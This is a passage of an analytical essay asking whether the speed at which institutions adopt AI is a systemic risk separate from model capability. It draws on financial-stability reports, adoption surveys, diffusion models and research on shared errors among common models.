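# Should the Pace of AI Integration Be Treated as a Risk Variable Separate from Capability?

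## What the pace of integration is and how it differs from capability

The pace of AI integration is the speed at which institutions build AI into their routine work. Suppose that a thousand banks, hospitals and public offices adopt the same AI model for the same tasks, either within one year or over ten. The model has the same capabilities in both cases, and the same thousand institutions end up depending on it. But in the fast case, ten times as many institutions adopt it in an average month, and the last one does so before anyone has seen how the model performs in a recession.

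Most assessments of AI risk start from what models can do. Treating pace as a separate risk variable means claiming that integrating the same model quickly is more dangerous (or, conceivably, less) than integrating it slowly. If that is right, a government worried about AI can act on the pace of integration as well as on the models. Otherwise, "rapid adoption" is mostly an indirect way of describing capability or how many institutions use AI. Financial regulators have worked on this question for longer than most, so much of the evidence comes from banking.

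### Terms

Capability is what an AI model can do when tested, regardless of who later uses it or how widely. Integration means building AI into an institution's routine work, so that decisions or services depend on it. A bank has integrated AI if it cannot approve a mortgage while its model is down, but not if a loan officer just asks a chatbot to tidy an email.

The adoption level is the share of institutions, tasks or decisions that use AI at a given time, and the pace of integration is how fast that share rises. In the European Union, 13% of companies outside finance reported using some form of AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier, as Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025). The level was 13% and the pace five percentage points a year. (Surveys like this count use of any kind, so they are a loose proxy for integration.)

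The pace of integration differs from operating speed, which is how fast an AI system acts once it is in use. A trading program that reacts in a millisecond does so whether its owner installed it over a weekend or after five years of trials.

Supplier concentration is the dependence of many institutions on a few providers of models, cloud services or chips. A monoculture occurs when many institutions rely on the same or very similar models, and so share their errors. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Two banks can run different models in one company's data centres, or run the same freely downloadable model on their own machines. In November 2026, researchers at the European Central Bank (ECB) found that institutions using the same technology can share risks even if they use it for different purposes, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers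 pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Such shared exposure is the usual source of systemic risk, the risk that a failure spreads until a whole system, such as finance, stops working.

### What people mean by "speed"

Public debate often conflates the pace of integration with other sources of AI risk. On 16 November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour that disrupts markets, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He also warned that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, may move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Both could happen even in a country that had adopted AI very slowly, because the herding comes from the similarity of the models and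 the bank runs from the speed at which agents operate. Reuters also reported that 87% of contacts in the Fed's survey that month named AI as a salient risk, and that their concerns were cyberattacks, complex financing and a stock market fall if AI earnings slow down, none of which is the pace of integration.

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. They list eleven existing features of AI that can worsen systemic risk, including "speed". They use the word to mean the speed of transactions and reactions, and their example is the flash crash, a sudden market plunge that high-speed trading sets off and that usually reverses soon after. The list has separate entries for concentration and model uniformity but none for the pace of adoption, even though Cecchetti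 and colleagues open with the concern that "rapid development and deployment" is generating risks to the financial system.

EU law has a related confusion, because it uses "systemic risk" for two different things. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators presume it has if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this test may miss smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure and may include expensive models that society has hardly integrated. They prefer the approach of an older law, the Digital Services Act, under which duties begin when an online platform or search engine averages 45 million users a month in the EU. The AI Act's threshold measures something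 close to capability, while the Digital Services Act's measures something close to an adoption level. The latter still doesn't measure pace, since a platform that reached 45 million users in six months would have the same duties as one that took fifteen years.

### The adoption curve

New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, which gives an S-shaped graph. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

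A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here A(t) is the adoption level at time t, K is the final level, t₀ is the moment at which half of the eventual adopters have adopted, and r sets how steep the curve is. The pace of integration is the slope:

dA/dt = r · A · (1 − A/K)

The slope is the product of two quantities, one of which rises as the other falls. When A is small, there are few users for others to copy or compete with, and when A is close to K, hardly anyone is left to join. The slope peaks at A = K/2, where it equals rK/4. Getting from 10% to 90% of the final level takes about 4.4/r years.

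In the fast case, adoption among the thousand institutions rises from 10% to 90% in one year, so r is about 4.4 and about 92 institutions a month switch over at the peak. In the slow case, the same rise takes ten years, so r is about 0.44 and the peak is about nine institutions a month. K is a thousand in both cases.

The formula also shows why you learn little from the pace of integration without knowing its level. In the slow case, about 40 institutions a year are joining both when 100 use the model and when 900 do. If the model failed, the result would be a nuisance at the earlier point but possibly a crisis at the later one.

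The curve counts each institution only as having adopted AI or not, so a bank with one cautious pilot counts as much as a bank whose lending depends on AI. K and r also depend on capability. A better model gives more institutions a reason to adopt, which raises K, and a reason to adopt sooner, which raises r. Real adoption figures therefore mix the effects of capability with those of pace.

### Three meanings of "separate"

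In the weakest sense, pace is "separate" from capability if the two are distinct concepts, meaning that one can change while the other stays the same. The example of the thousand institutions is enough to show this. A laboratory can improve a model that nobody outside has used, and a model can spread for years without improving.

A further claim is causal: pace adds to risk even when capability is held fixed. A practical claim is that somebody can control pace without controlling capability. Either claim could be true without the other. Fast adoption might do real harm even if no regulator could slow it. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that employees may be using AI without knowing it, because it is inside software they already had. In such a case, there is no decision to adopt that a supervisor could delay. Conversely, a regulator might easily slow adoption without reducing risk.

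One test of the causal claim is whether expected harm changes when only the speed of adoption varies, while capability and the final adoption level stay fixed. On the curve, this means comparing two values of r with the same model and the same K. This is more a thought experiment than a measurement, because no one can repeat the same decade at a different speed. Each of its terms also needs to be defined carefully.

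Holding capability fixed requires more than using the same model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how capability can improve without advances in the underlying model. A user can spend more computing power while the model works on an answer, connect it to tools and other software, or give it access to restricted assets such as classified data. The paper's best example is Google's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Two banks with the same model can therefore have systems of quite different capability. The test is meaningful only if it holds fixed the whole system the institution uses, including the model, its tools and its computing budget.

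Faster integration also increases exposure. Suppose each institution using the model has the same small chance of an accident every year, independently of the others. Over ten years, steady take-up within the first year produces 9,500 institution-years of use, while steady take-up across the whole decade produces 5,000. The faster rollout will see nearly twice as many accidents, and nearly twice the benefits, because more institutions had the model for longer. This difference comes from the adoption level added up over time. Pace matters in its own right only if it changes the harm per institution-year.

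It is less clear whether to hold supplier concentration fixed. If haste drives institutions to buy whatever the largest supplier has ready, then concentration is one of the ways pace causes harm, and holding it fixed would hide that effect. But Cecchetti and colleagues attribute concentration to the extreme cost of developing and maintaining the underlying systems, which would keep the number of suppliers small at any pace. Both explanations could be true, so it is probably sensible to let concentration vary where haste plausibly caused it and hold it fixed where cost did.

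People who think pace matters usually point to one of three mechanisms. Herding means that many institutions act alike at once (experimenters use the word more strictly, for people who ignore their own information to follow others). Brittleness means that a system works well in normal conditions but fails badly when a component fails or conditions change. Loss of oversight happens when the rate of adoption exceeds oversight capacity, the number of AI uses an institution or supervisor can properly review in a given time.

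At first glance, only loss of oversight depends directly on the pace of integration. A supervisor who can review twenty new adopters a month can keep up with nine but not with 92. Herding seems the least likely to depend on pace, since a thousand institutions using the same model would probably act alike however long they took to install it. Brittleness depends on whether the old procedures, and the people who knew them, are still around when the model fails.

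### Who has raised the question

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters. In the FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the board singled out four vulnerabilities with the potential to increase systemic risk:

- Third-party dependencies and service provider concentration: financial institutions rely on specialised hardware, cloud services and ready-made models from a highly concentrated market, so trouble at a key provider could reach many of them.
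- Market correlations: widespread use of common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing move together and amplify stress.
- Cyber: attackers who use AI could strike more often and do more damage, while institutions' heavy use of data and outside services gives them more places to strike.
- Model risk, data quality and governance: institutions may be unable to explain a model's outputs or to check the data behind it.

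All four could arise at any pace, because they depend on how widely institutions use AI, how similar their models are, who supplies them and what attackers can do. The same summary does cite "the fast pace of innovation and AI integration", but as one reason, along with limited data on usage, that vulnerabilities are hard to monitor. This is a modest version of the oversight argument.

The board's other statements sound stronger. In a press release issued the same day, the FSB (2024) stated that "rapid adoption" may amplify the four vulnerabilities. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the board expected that adoption could be "both extensive and rapid" and added that "such rapid adoption may introduce financial stability vulnerabilities". It credited the point to its earlier report and restated the same four vulnerabilities.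 The vulnerabilities described in that passage could come entirely from how extensive adoption is, and the passage does not help a reader decide whether extensive but slow adoption would be any safer.

Other central bankers have come closer to separating integration from capability. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements' summary of the FSB's report, presents wider integration and technological breakthroughs as two distinct developments. In *Agents of change*, a speech published by the Bank of England on 30 June, Sarah Breeden (2026) named four channels that will shape the transition to AI. They are capability, for example whether models learn to improve themselves; capacity, whether computing power keeps up with demand; diffusion, "where adoption takes hold across sectors and tasks"; and finance, the mix of debt and equity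 that pays for the investment.

Breeden, a central banker, thus lists capability and diffusion separately, which supports the conceptual claim but does little to support the causal one. She defined diffusion by where adoption happens, without mentioning how fast, and called the four channels interdependent. Most of her remarks about speed concern capability growth or operating speed. She cited estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled roughly every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024, and she expected finance to operate "more autonomously, at scale and speed".

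Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026), published in November, reports a warning from Cornelia Holthausen, an ECB official, that rapid advances in technology pose multiple risks to financial stability. Only the "too fast" in the title concerns a rate, and the rate Holthausen describes is that of technical progress. A bank could respond to her warning by integrating AI more slowly, but the warning would apply equally if banks were already integrating it slowly.

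Outside finance, the paper on non-model gains by Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI comes closest to arguing for looking beyond capability. They use "diffusion effects" for the aggregate results of widespread deployment and of interactions between AI systems, such as monoculture and cascading failures. They argue that testing a model before release cannot predict these effects, which is a good reason to govern more than models. Their paper also lends some support to the practical claim, because they look to measures aimed at companies and AI agents.

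The paper is of limited help for two reasons. It describes the outcome of diffusion as a "collective capability", which treats diffusion as part of capability when one would want to keep the two separate. It also focuses on how widely AI spreads, and predicts that more capable systems will be deployed more widely, so in its account diffusion largely follows capability.

Meanwhile, the FSB has moved from describing AI adoption to guiding it. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that the board set out twelve sound practices for financial institutions in October. This guidance applies to the institutions that use AI, not to the models, so authorities evidently think they have some influence over integration.

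Financial authorities may not be able to tell how fast AI adoption is going. Early in 2025 the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, but their definitions of AI varied widely, most of the firms' reporting was voluntary, and supervisors typically ran their surveys ad hoc. Pace is the change in the level of adoption between two measurements taken the same way at different times, so even a good survey cannot measure it if it is run only once.

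## How fast AI is being adopted and what sets the speed

Recent estimates of AI adoption range from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths, depending on whom researchers asked and what they counted as use. The differences between surveys are much larger than a year's growth in any one of them, so comparing last year's figure from one source with this year's from another can yield almost any rate of adoption.

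### What the surveys count

The US Census Bureau publishes the most frequent figures. Every two weeks it sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to some 200,000 businesses, and about 20,000 answered each round in late 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note. Kent Applied, a consultancy, collects the results in its tracker, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

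Other estimates of AI adoption come from different sources. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) surveys employed Americans aged 18 to 64 about whether they use generative AI for their job. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The payments company Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product, rather than using a survey. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) presents Ramp's figure alongside one from the consultancy McKinsey. *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026), a speech by a member of the ECB's Executive Board, gives results from the bank's survey of euro area consumers.

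| Population | What counts as adoption | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US employer businesses | Used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% | Sept–Oct 2026 | Kent Applied |
| US businesses in Ramp's payment data | Paid for an AI product or service that month | 55.9% | Sept 2026 | Benaich |
| US workers aged 18–64 | Use generative AI for their job | 45.2% | Second quarter of 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
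| Euro area workers | Personally use AI in their work | 40% | 2025 | Lane |
| US labour force, grouped by employer | Work at a firm that has adopted AI | 78% | Nov 2025 | Allen |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Executive reports that the firm actively uses AI | 69% | Published Feb 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Organisations in 97 countries (McKinsey) | Respondent reports regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% | May–June 2026 | Benaich |

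Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because some count firms and others count people. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees employ 56%, and large firms use AI more. A survey that weights all firms equally will therefore produce a lower number than one that weights them by employment. Allen thinks this explains a considerable share of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% at the end of 2025 and the 78% in the table, which is from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives.

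In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census Bureau's answers by employment, which raised the adoption figure for November 2025 to January 2026 from 18% to 32%. That closes 14 points of a 60-point gap, so most of the gap must have other causes. The most likely are who answers and how they interpret the question. A tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents say they do not know whether their firm uses AI. Senior executives may know more, but as Allen points out, they may also feel pressure to report using it.

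The wording of survey questions also greatly affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and a firm that used it only in its accounts department could reasonably answer "no". By late 2025 about 10% of businesses were answering "yes". The bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and measured adoption rose to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Joining the two series would show a false rise of eight points in a few weeks.

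The wording changed again in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that an executive order had led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, compared with 24.6% under the old name. The new name seems to have had little effect on the results, though two surveys are limited evidence.

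Ramp's index covers only businesses in Ramp's transaction data, which may well be keener on new software than most. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nonetheless presents it as showing that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, though it notes that the index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software.

None of these is a good measure of integration. In November 2025, 41% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week, according to Allen. In a February 2026 Gallup poll, half of employees used AI at least sometimes during the year, but 28% did so daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of businesses that use AI do so in three or fewer functions. The executives whom Yotzov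 and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Very little of this use involves the kind of dependence where work would stop if the model became unavailable.

### The 52% of financial firms

In the debate about financial stability, people have already confused trying AI with depending on it. Covering Breeden's June speech for Reuters, Seers reported that 52% of finance firms "are already using agentic AI". The number comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). But Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the 52% as "experimenting" with agents. A bank with an agent in a test environment would count towards the figure, even though switching the agent off would not affect its customers.

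The sample also calls for some caution. FinTech Global's *FinTechs dominate customer-facing AI use cases with mobile money gap widest* reports that the Cambridge researchers had 628 respondents in 151 countries, including 203 fintech companies and only 149 traditional financial institutions. That is about one traditional institution per country on average. Digital Today reports that the fieldwork ran from October 2025 to January 2026, so the number was already some months old when it became part of the debate in June.

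The same survey puts overall AI adoption in financial services at 81%. The Census Bureau's figure for US financial businesses at the end of 2025 was about 30%, and 63% of American workers in the sector used generative AI for work, according to Allen. All three figures may be right, but none measures how many large banks let a model make or shape lending, trading or payment decisions, which anyone worried about banks failing together would want to know.

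### Working out a pace

The Census Bureau kept the same wording for its survey question on AI use from November 2025 to early October 2026, which is long enough to compute a pace. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in the survey ending on 16 November to 24.6% in the one ending on 4 October, a gain of 7.3 percentage points in 46 weeks, or 8.3 points a year. Results vary from survey to survey, so averaging the first six and the last six gives a more reliable estimate. Those averages are 17.9% and 23.3%, and their midpoints are 36 weeks apart, which gives a pace of 7.8 points a year.

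The pace also rose during that time. Across the 24 surveys, grouped into four blocks of six, the average rose by 1.0 point between the first and second blocks, then by 1.9, then by 2.5. The annual pace therefore went from about 4.5 points to about 11.

These figures can go into the logistic formula to give the steepness r, if one is willing to guess the final level K:

r = (1/Δt) · ln[ A₂(K − A₁) / (A₁(K − A₂)) ]

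Here A₁ and A₂ are the two averages and Δt is the time between them, 0.69 years. If every business eventually uses AI, K is 100% and r is about 0.48, so adoption would take around nine years to rise from 10% to 90%. If only half ever do, K is 50% and r is about 0.65, so adoption would take about seven years to rise from 10% to 90% of that ceiling. The nine-year estimate is close to the slow case among the thousand institutions, where adoption took ten years.

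The worker survey shows a similar steepness at a much higher level. Bick and colleagues report that the share of employed Americans using generative AI for work rose from 35.1% in the second quarter of 2025 to 45.2% a year later. That is about ten points in a year, or an r of about 0.42 with K at 100%. I would not rely too heavily on this agreement, because the same series barely moved at first, going from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 32.7% two quarters later. Real adoption evidently doesn't have the constant r of a logistic curve.

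Businesses have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption of AI. Bonney and colleagues report that 22% of businesses surveyed by the Census Bureau between November 2025 and January 2026 expected to be using AI within six months. By July, just under 22% were using it. If adoption mostly follows plans, a supervisor could anticipate much of it by asking businesses what they plan to do.

### Earlier technologies

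Whether eight or ten points a year is fast depends on the comparison. In *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) built a dataset of technologies far larger than any before it. They used OpenAI's models to pick out historically significant technologies from the titles of 18 million English Wikipedia articles. A larger model then supplied the year each technology had its first working prototype and the year its intended users had widely adopted it. The intended users can be a small group, such as chip factories for an advanced lithography machine.

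For roughly 25,000 technologies invented between 1800 and 2010, the lag between the two dates fell from 40–60 years in the nineteenth century to about five years recently (the paper elsewhere gives five to ten). In a straight-line fit, the lag falls by 0.224 years for each later year of invention, or about 45 years over two centuries. Lane reproduced the chart in his speech and took it as one reason to expect AI to spread quickly.

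There is a problem with the recent end of that chart. To be in the dataset, a technology must have spread by 2025, so an invention from 2005 can have a lag of 20 years at most. If it is going to take 50, it is simply missing. The paper deals with this by dropping everything invented after 2010, but a cushion of 15 years is thin when lags of 40 years used to be normal. The decline started long before this could matter much, so the direction is probably right and the five years probably too short. (OpenAI supported the research, and its models supplied the dates, although the team checked a sample by hand.)

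Bick and colleagues draw a more cautious comparison with the computer. They found that, counting from the first mass-market product in each case, generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer by late 2024. It was ahead of both the PC and the internet only when they included use at home. Lane makes a stronger claim for the euro area, where the share of workers using AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. He says PCs and the internet took about a decade to reach similar levels.

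Asirvatham and colleagues found that AI has the traits of technologies that spread unusually slowly, the opposite of what they had expected. They divided each technology's lag by the average lag of others invented within three years of it, then examined which traits went with longer or shorter lags. Software spread barely faster than its contemporaries, and technologies that resemble AI in being easy to use, costly to develop and dependent on research breakthroughs spread more slowly. The researchers still expect AI to be adopted quickly, because the long decline in lags outweighs these differences.

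### What speeds adoption up or slows it down

The same exercise gives rough effect sizes for several traits that people usually think set the pace. The figures below show how much longer or shorter a technology's lag was, relative to its contemporaries, when it had one standard deviation more of the trait.

| Trait | Change in adoption lag |
|---|---|
| Useless in its early days | +19% |
| Expensive | +12% |
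| Productive use requires the business to reorganise | +5.5% |
| Takes a long time to install | +4% |
| Intense competition to develop it | −2% |
| Strong geopolitical incentives | −4% |
| Well financed | −7% |
| Widespread excitement among intended users | −13% |

The paper notes that these are correlations. The same language model supplied both the dates and the ratings, so its ratings of how exciting a technology is may partly reflect how quickly people adopted it. All the traits together explain 23% of the variation. Still, the table is a useful corrective to explanations that rely on a single cause.

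On the surface, price and ease of installation mostly favour fast adoption of AI. Developing a model is very expensive, but trying one is cheap, and Lane notes that AI runs on hardware and software that firms already have. Employees can start using it before management has made any decision. The expense comes later, when a business has to rearrange its work around the model, which is also when use becomes integration. So AI's low initial price and easy installation are a poor guide to how quickly a bank will depend on it.

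Evidence on what integration costs banks is poor. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) estimates that adopting generative AI cut return on equity by 5.2 percentage points at smaller US banks and 1.3 points at larger ones, which would give small banks a good reason to wait. But the paper counts a bank as an adopter once its filings mention generative AI keywords. It also covers 2023, when several US regional banks failed and many small banks' profits suffered for reasons unrelated to generative AI. A five-point fall seems far too large for the software to have caused.

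Competition and management are harder to measure, but the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues offers some evidence. Nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years, yet they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Firms are therefore adopting AI largely because they expect future gains. Better models can raise those expectations, but so can rivals' announcements and what shareholders want to hear. A firm that buys AI because of rivals or shareholders speeds up adoption regardless of what the models can do.

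Managers are heavy adopters of AI. According to Bick and colleagues, the share of US workers in management occupations who used generative AI for work rose from 49.6% to 71.9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. That 22-point rise was more than twice the rise for workers as a whole. People who use AI every week are probably quicker to approve it for their departments, but the survey doesn't test this.

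Governments both speed up and slow down AI adoption. The EU has introduced two funding schemes, the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy, and Lane says China is working intensively to spread AI across its whole economy. He worries that slow adoption would widen Europe's productivity gap with China and the US. History suggests that this kind of rivalry matters most in military technology, which spread with lags 27% shorter than those of other technologies of the same period. Asirvatham and colleagues attribute this to the urgency of war, since an army that commissions a weapon at the start of a war needs it before the war ends.

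Lane lists EU rules among the things that slow AI adoption in Europe, because they can create uncertainty and raise costs for early adopters. He also lists the prevalence of small firms, shallow markets for risky finance and slow movement of workers between jobs, but does not say how much each factor contributes. Seers reported that the Bank of England is now considering rules specifically for AI in finance, after years of maintaining that existing frameworks were enough. Those rules would change what banks must do before they rely on an AI agent, and probably how soon they rely on one.

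### How much of the pace comes from capability

One objection to treating pace as a separate variable is that better models cause faster adoption. If so, the two will always rise together, and measuring capability is mostly enough. This objection has considerable merit. Of the traits in the table above, early uselessness delayed a technology the most, and it is about the closest thing in that dataset to low capability. The Ramp index jumped in the months after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and US adoption sped up during 2026 while models were improving.

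We cannot tell from a time series like this what sets the speed of adoption, because prices, budgets, habits and expectations also changed over the same period, and any of them could have affected it. A better test is to compare institutions that could buy the same models at the same time.

In Willison's analysis of the Census data, the share of American businesses with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from around 30% in the six surveys ending in late January 2026 to 40.7% in the six ending in early October. That is about 15 percentage points a year, roughly double the pace for all businesses, even though small businesses had access to the same chatbots. The share for large firms is partly inflated because a firm with a thousand employees can answer yes if only one department uses AI, but this doesn't obviously explain why the share is rising faster.

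Adoption also varies by industry. Under the Census Bureau's old wording, the share of financial businesses using AI rose by 9.3 points in the year to September 2025, compared with 3.9 points for all businesses. Allen notes that growth slowed in most large industries around the second quarter of that year, but not in finance. Health care's lead over the average business shrank from 2.9 points to 1.8 during the following year, and nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other ambulatory care, according to Kent Applied.

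Someone who thinks capability explains the speed of adoption can reply that these comparisons don't hold capability fixed. The same model is much better at drafting a credit memo than at lifting a patient out of bed. On this view, capability should be measured at the work in question, and AI has been more capable at the work done in finance than at the work done in a nursing home.

This reply can be tested, because economists have scored occupations by how much of their work AI could do. The team behind the US worker survey compared these exposure scores with actual use among nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that some of the scores explain roughly half of the variation in adoption between occupations. Among medical secretaries and administrative assistants, however, the scores predicted that 61% would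 use AI, and only 16.8% did. AI can presumably handle their appointment letters as well as it handles other office workers' letters, but they work with sensitive records, and the researchers point to privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes as reasons for low use in this kind of work.

Special education teachers and office machine repairers, by contrast, used AI at about twice the predicted rate, apparently because they had some freedom to decide how to do their jobs and found uses that the scores didn't reflect. The scores were also poor predictors of which individuals would adopt AI. In most occupations, some people use AI while most of their colleagues, who do the same work and have access to the same models, do not. Experience seems to matter, since workers who had used generative AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks.

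How well AI can do a job explains perhaps half of the differences in adoption between occupations and much less of the differences between people. These are differences in the level of adoption, but nearly everyone started close to zero in late 2022, so a lower level today means a slower average pace since then. The exposure scores are imperfect measures of what models can do, and better scores might explain more, but they would have to be much better to lower a predicted 61% to 16.8%.

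Comparisons between countries ought to be the best evidence, since a bank in Frankfurt can buy much the same models as one in New York, but the surveys aren't directly comparable. Lane says that European firms deploy AI significantly less than American ones. Yet 13% of EU companies reported using AI in 2024, while Allen's figures imply that under 6% of American businesses did in September of that year, though the Census Bureau asked a narrower question. Among workers, the share using AI in the euro area was 40% in 2025, almost identical to the American figure that November, but the ECB asked about any kind of AI and the American researchers asked only about generative AI. Europe may well be slower, but these surveys can't establish whether it is, or why.

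### Slow organisations and normal technology

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the most developed case that pace has its own causes in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products with those methods, and deciding to adopt the products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Electricity and the internet changed the economy only after businesses had worked out how to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades for AI too, however quickly the models improve.

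People often take "normal" to mean that AI is a minor matter or has stopped improving, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) to correct this. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than the speed of progress in the models will.

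They contrast this with technological determinism, their term for the view that a superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. They argue that many heads of AI companies hold this view, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the development of models. They also criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They think slowing change can provide valuable time, but that bottlenecks such as lengthy clinical trials should be studied and perhaps eased.

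The adoption figures are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, even though adoption looks fast for a process they expect to take decades. Forty-five per cent of workers use a chatbot, but it's possible that hardly any firms have reorganised themselves. Nine in ten executives report no effect on jobs or productivity, which is more or less what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The historical lags are a more serious challenge. If widespread adoption now takes five or ten years where it once took fifty, organisations have learned to change faster or need to change less, and the estimate of decades may rely too heavily on the example of electricity. But Asirvatham and colleagues measured the time until people widely used a technology, and widespread use can come long before the full economic effects.

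If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, you cannot predict how fast institutions will come to depend on AI models from what the models can do, so pace needs measuring separately. Slow organisations leave more time before society depends on AI, but it is less clear whether they make it safer. Staff and purchasing departments can take up a new tool within months, while retraining people, rewriting procedures and deciding who answers for mistakes takes years. A slow organisation that takes up AI fast will therefore have a good deal of it in use before anyone has adapted. Lane similarly concludes from the shrinking lags that faster adoption inevitably brings more friction, because workers and businesses have less time to adjust.

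## How common models make institutions act alike

If the institutions that adopt AI quickly all adopt the same model, they may make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose forty investment funds use the same language model to read company news. A car parts maker changes its accounting method, and the model wrongly takes this as a sign that the company cannot pay its debts. All forty funds get the same warning, and those that trust it sell the company's bonds within the hour. Few buyers are ready that quickly, so the price drops.

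The fall in price then gives other investors a reason to sell, whatever they think of the company. Some have borrowed against their bonds, and their lenders now want more collateral. Some funds must sell whatever they can because their customers see the losses and ask for their money back. Economists call these forced sales at poor prices "fire sales", and each one lowers the price for the next seller.

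This sequence can stop at any step. The funds' models may disagree, or a manager may overrule them. Better-informed investors may buy as soon as the bonds look cheap, and if nobody has borrowed much, the selling may stop there. Barr, the Federal Reserve governor, described the first step in November 2026, when he said that traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to new information in similar ways, according to EconoTimes. But he added that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, so for now a person presumably still reviews most warnings before anything is sold.

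### Shared error and herding

Each of the forty funds would have sold even if no other fund had been using the model, so they were not copying one another. A trader who herds in the strict sense sells because others are selling, although she would have bought based on her own analysis. Hansen and Lee note in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) that some economists call it "spurious herding" when traders act alike because they have the same information. Collusion differs from both because colluding traders coordinate to raise their profits.

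Hansen and Lee think that transparency, better incentives and measures such as trading halts can reduce irrational copying. But regulators could not use these to make the forty funds' model better at reading accounts. The funds would need a second model, other data or a sceptical analyst to improve on its reading.

This also matters for interpreting the experiments, because an AI trader that never follows the crowd can still sell at the same moment as everyone else if they all use the same model and read the same news.

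### How often models make the same mistake

The best-known theoretical result on monoculture is in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), where Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that a group can do worse when everyone uses the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each member's own judgement. In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants, one after the other. If both use the same ranking, the second firm hires the applicant ranked second, and both firms pass over a good applicant whom the algorithm underrates. If each firm forms its own opinion, the second may spot someone the first missed. Each firm can still have good reason to prefer the algorithm for its accuracy, so both may adopt it and end up with worse hires than before.

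How much this matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites two measurements from 2025. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Some of the difference may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would fool people too. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as capability increases.

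Answering exam questions differs from trading, so Ross and colleagues tested trading decisions directly. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied in the gap between the asset's price and its fair value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. If an asset is worth $120 and costs $100, a sensible trader buys because of the $20 gap. The researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap, subtracted that response, and checked whether what remained was similar across models.

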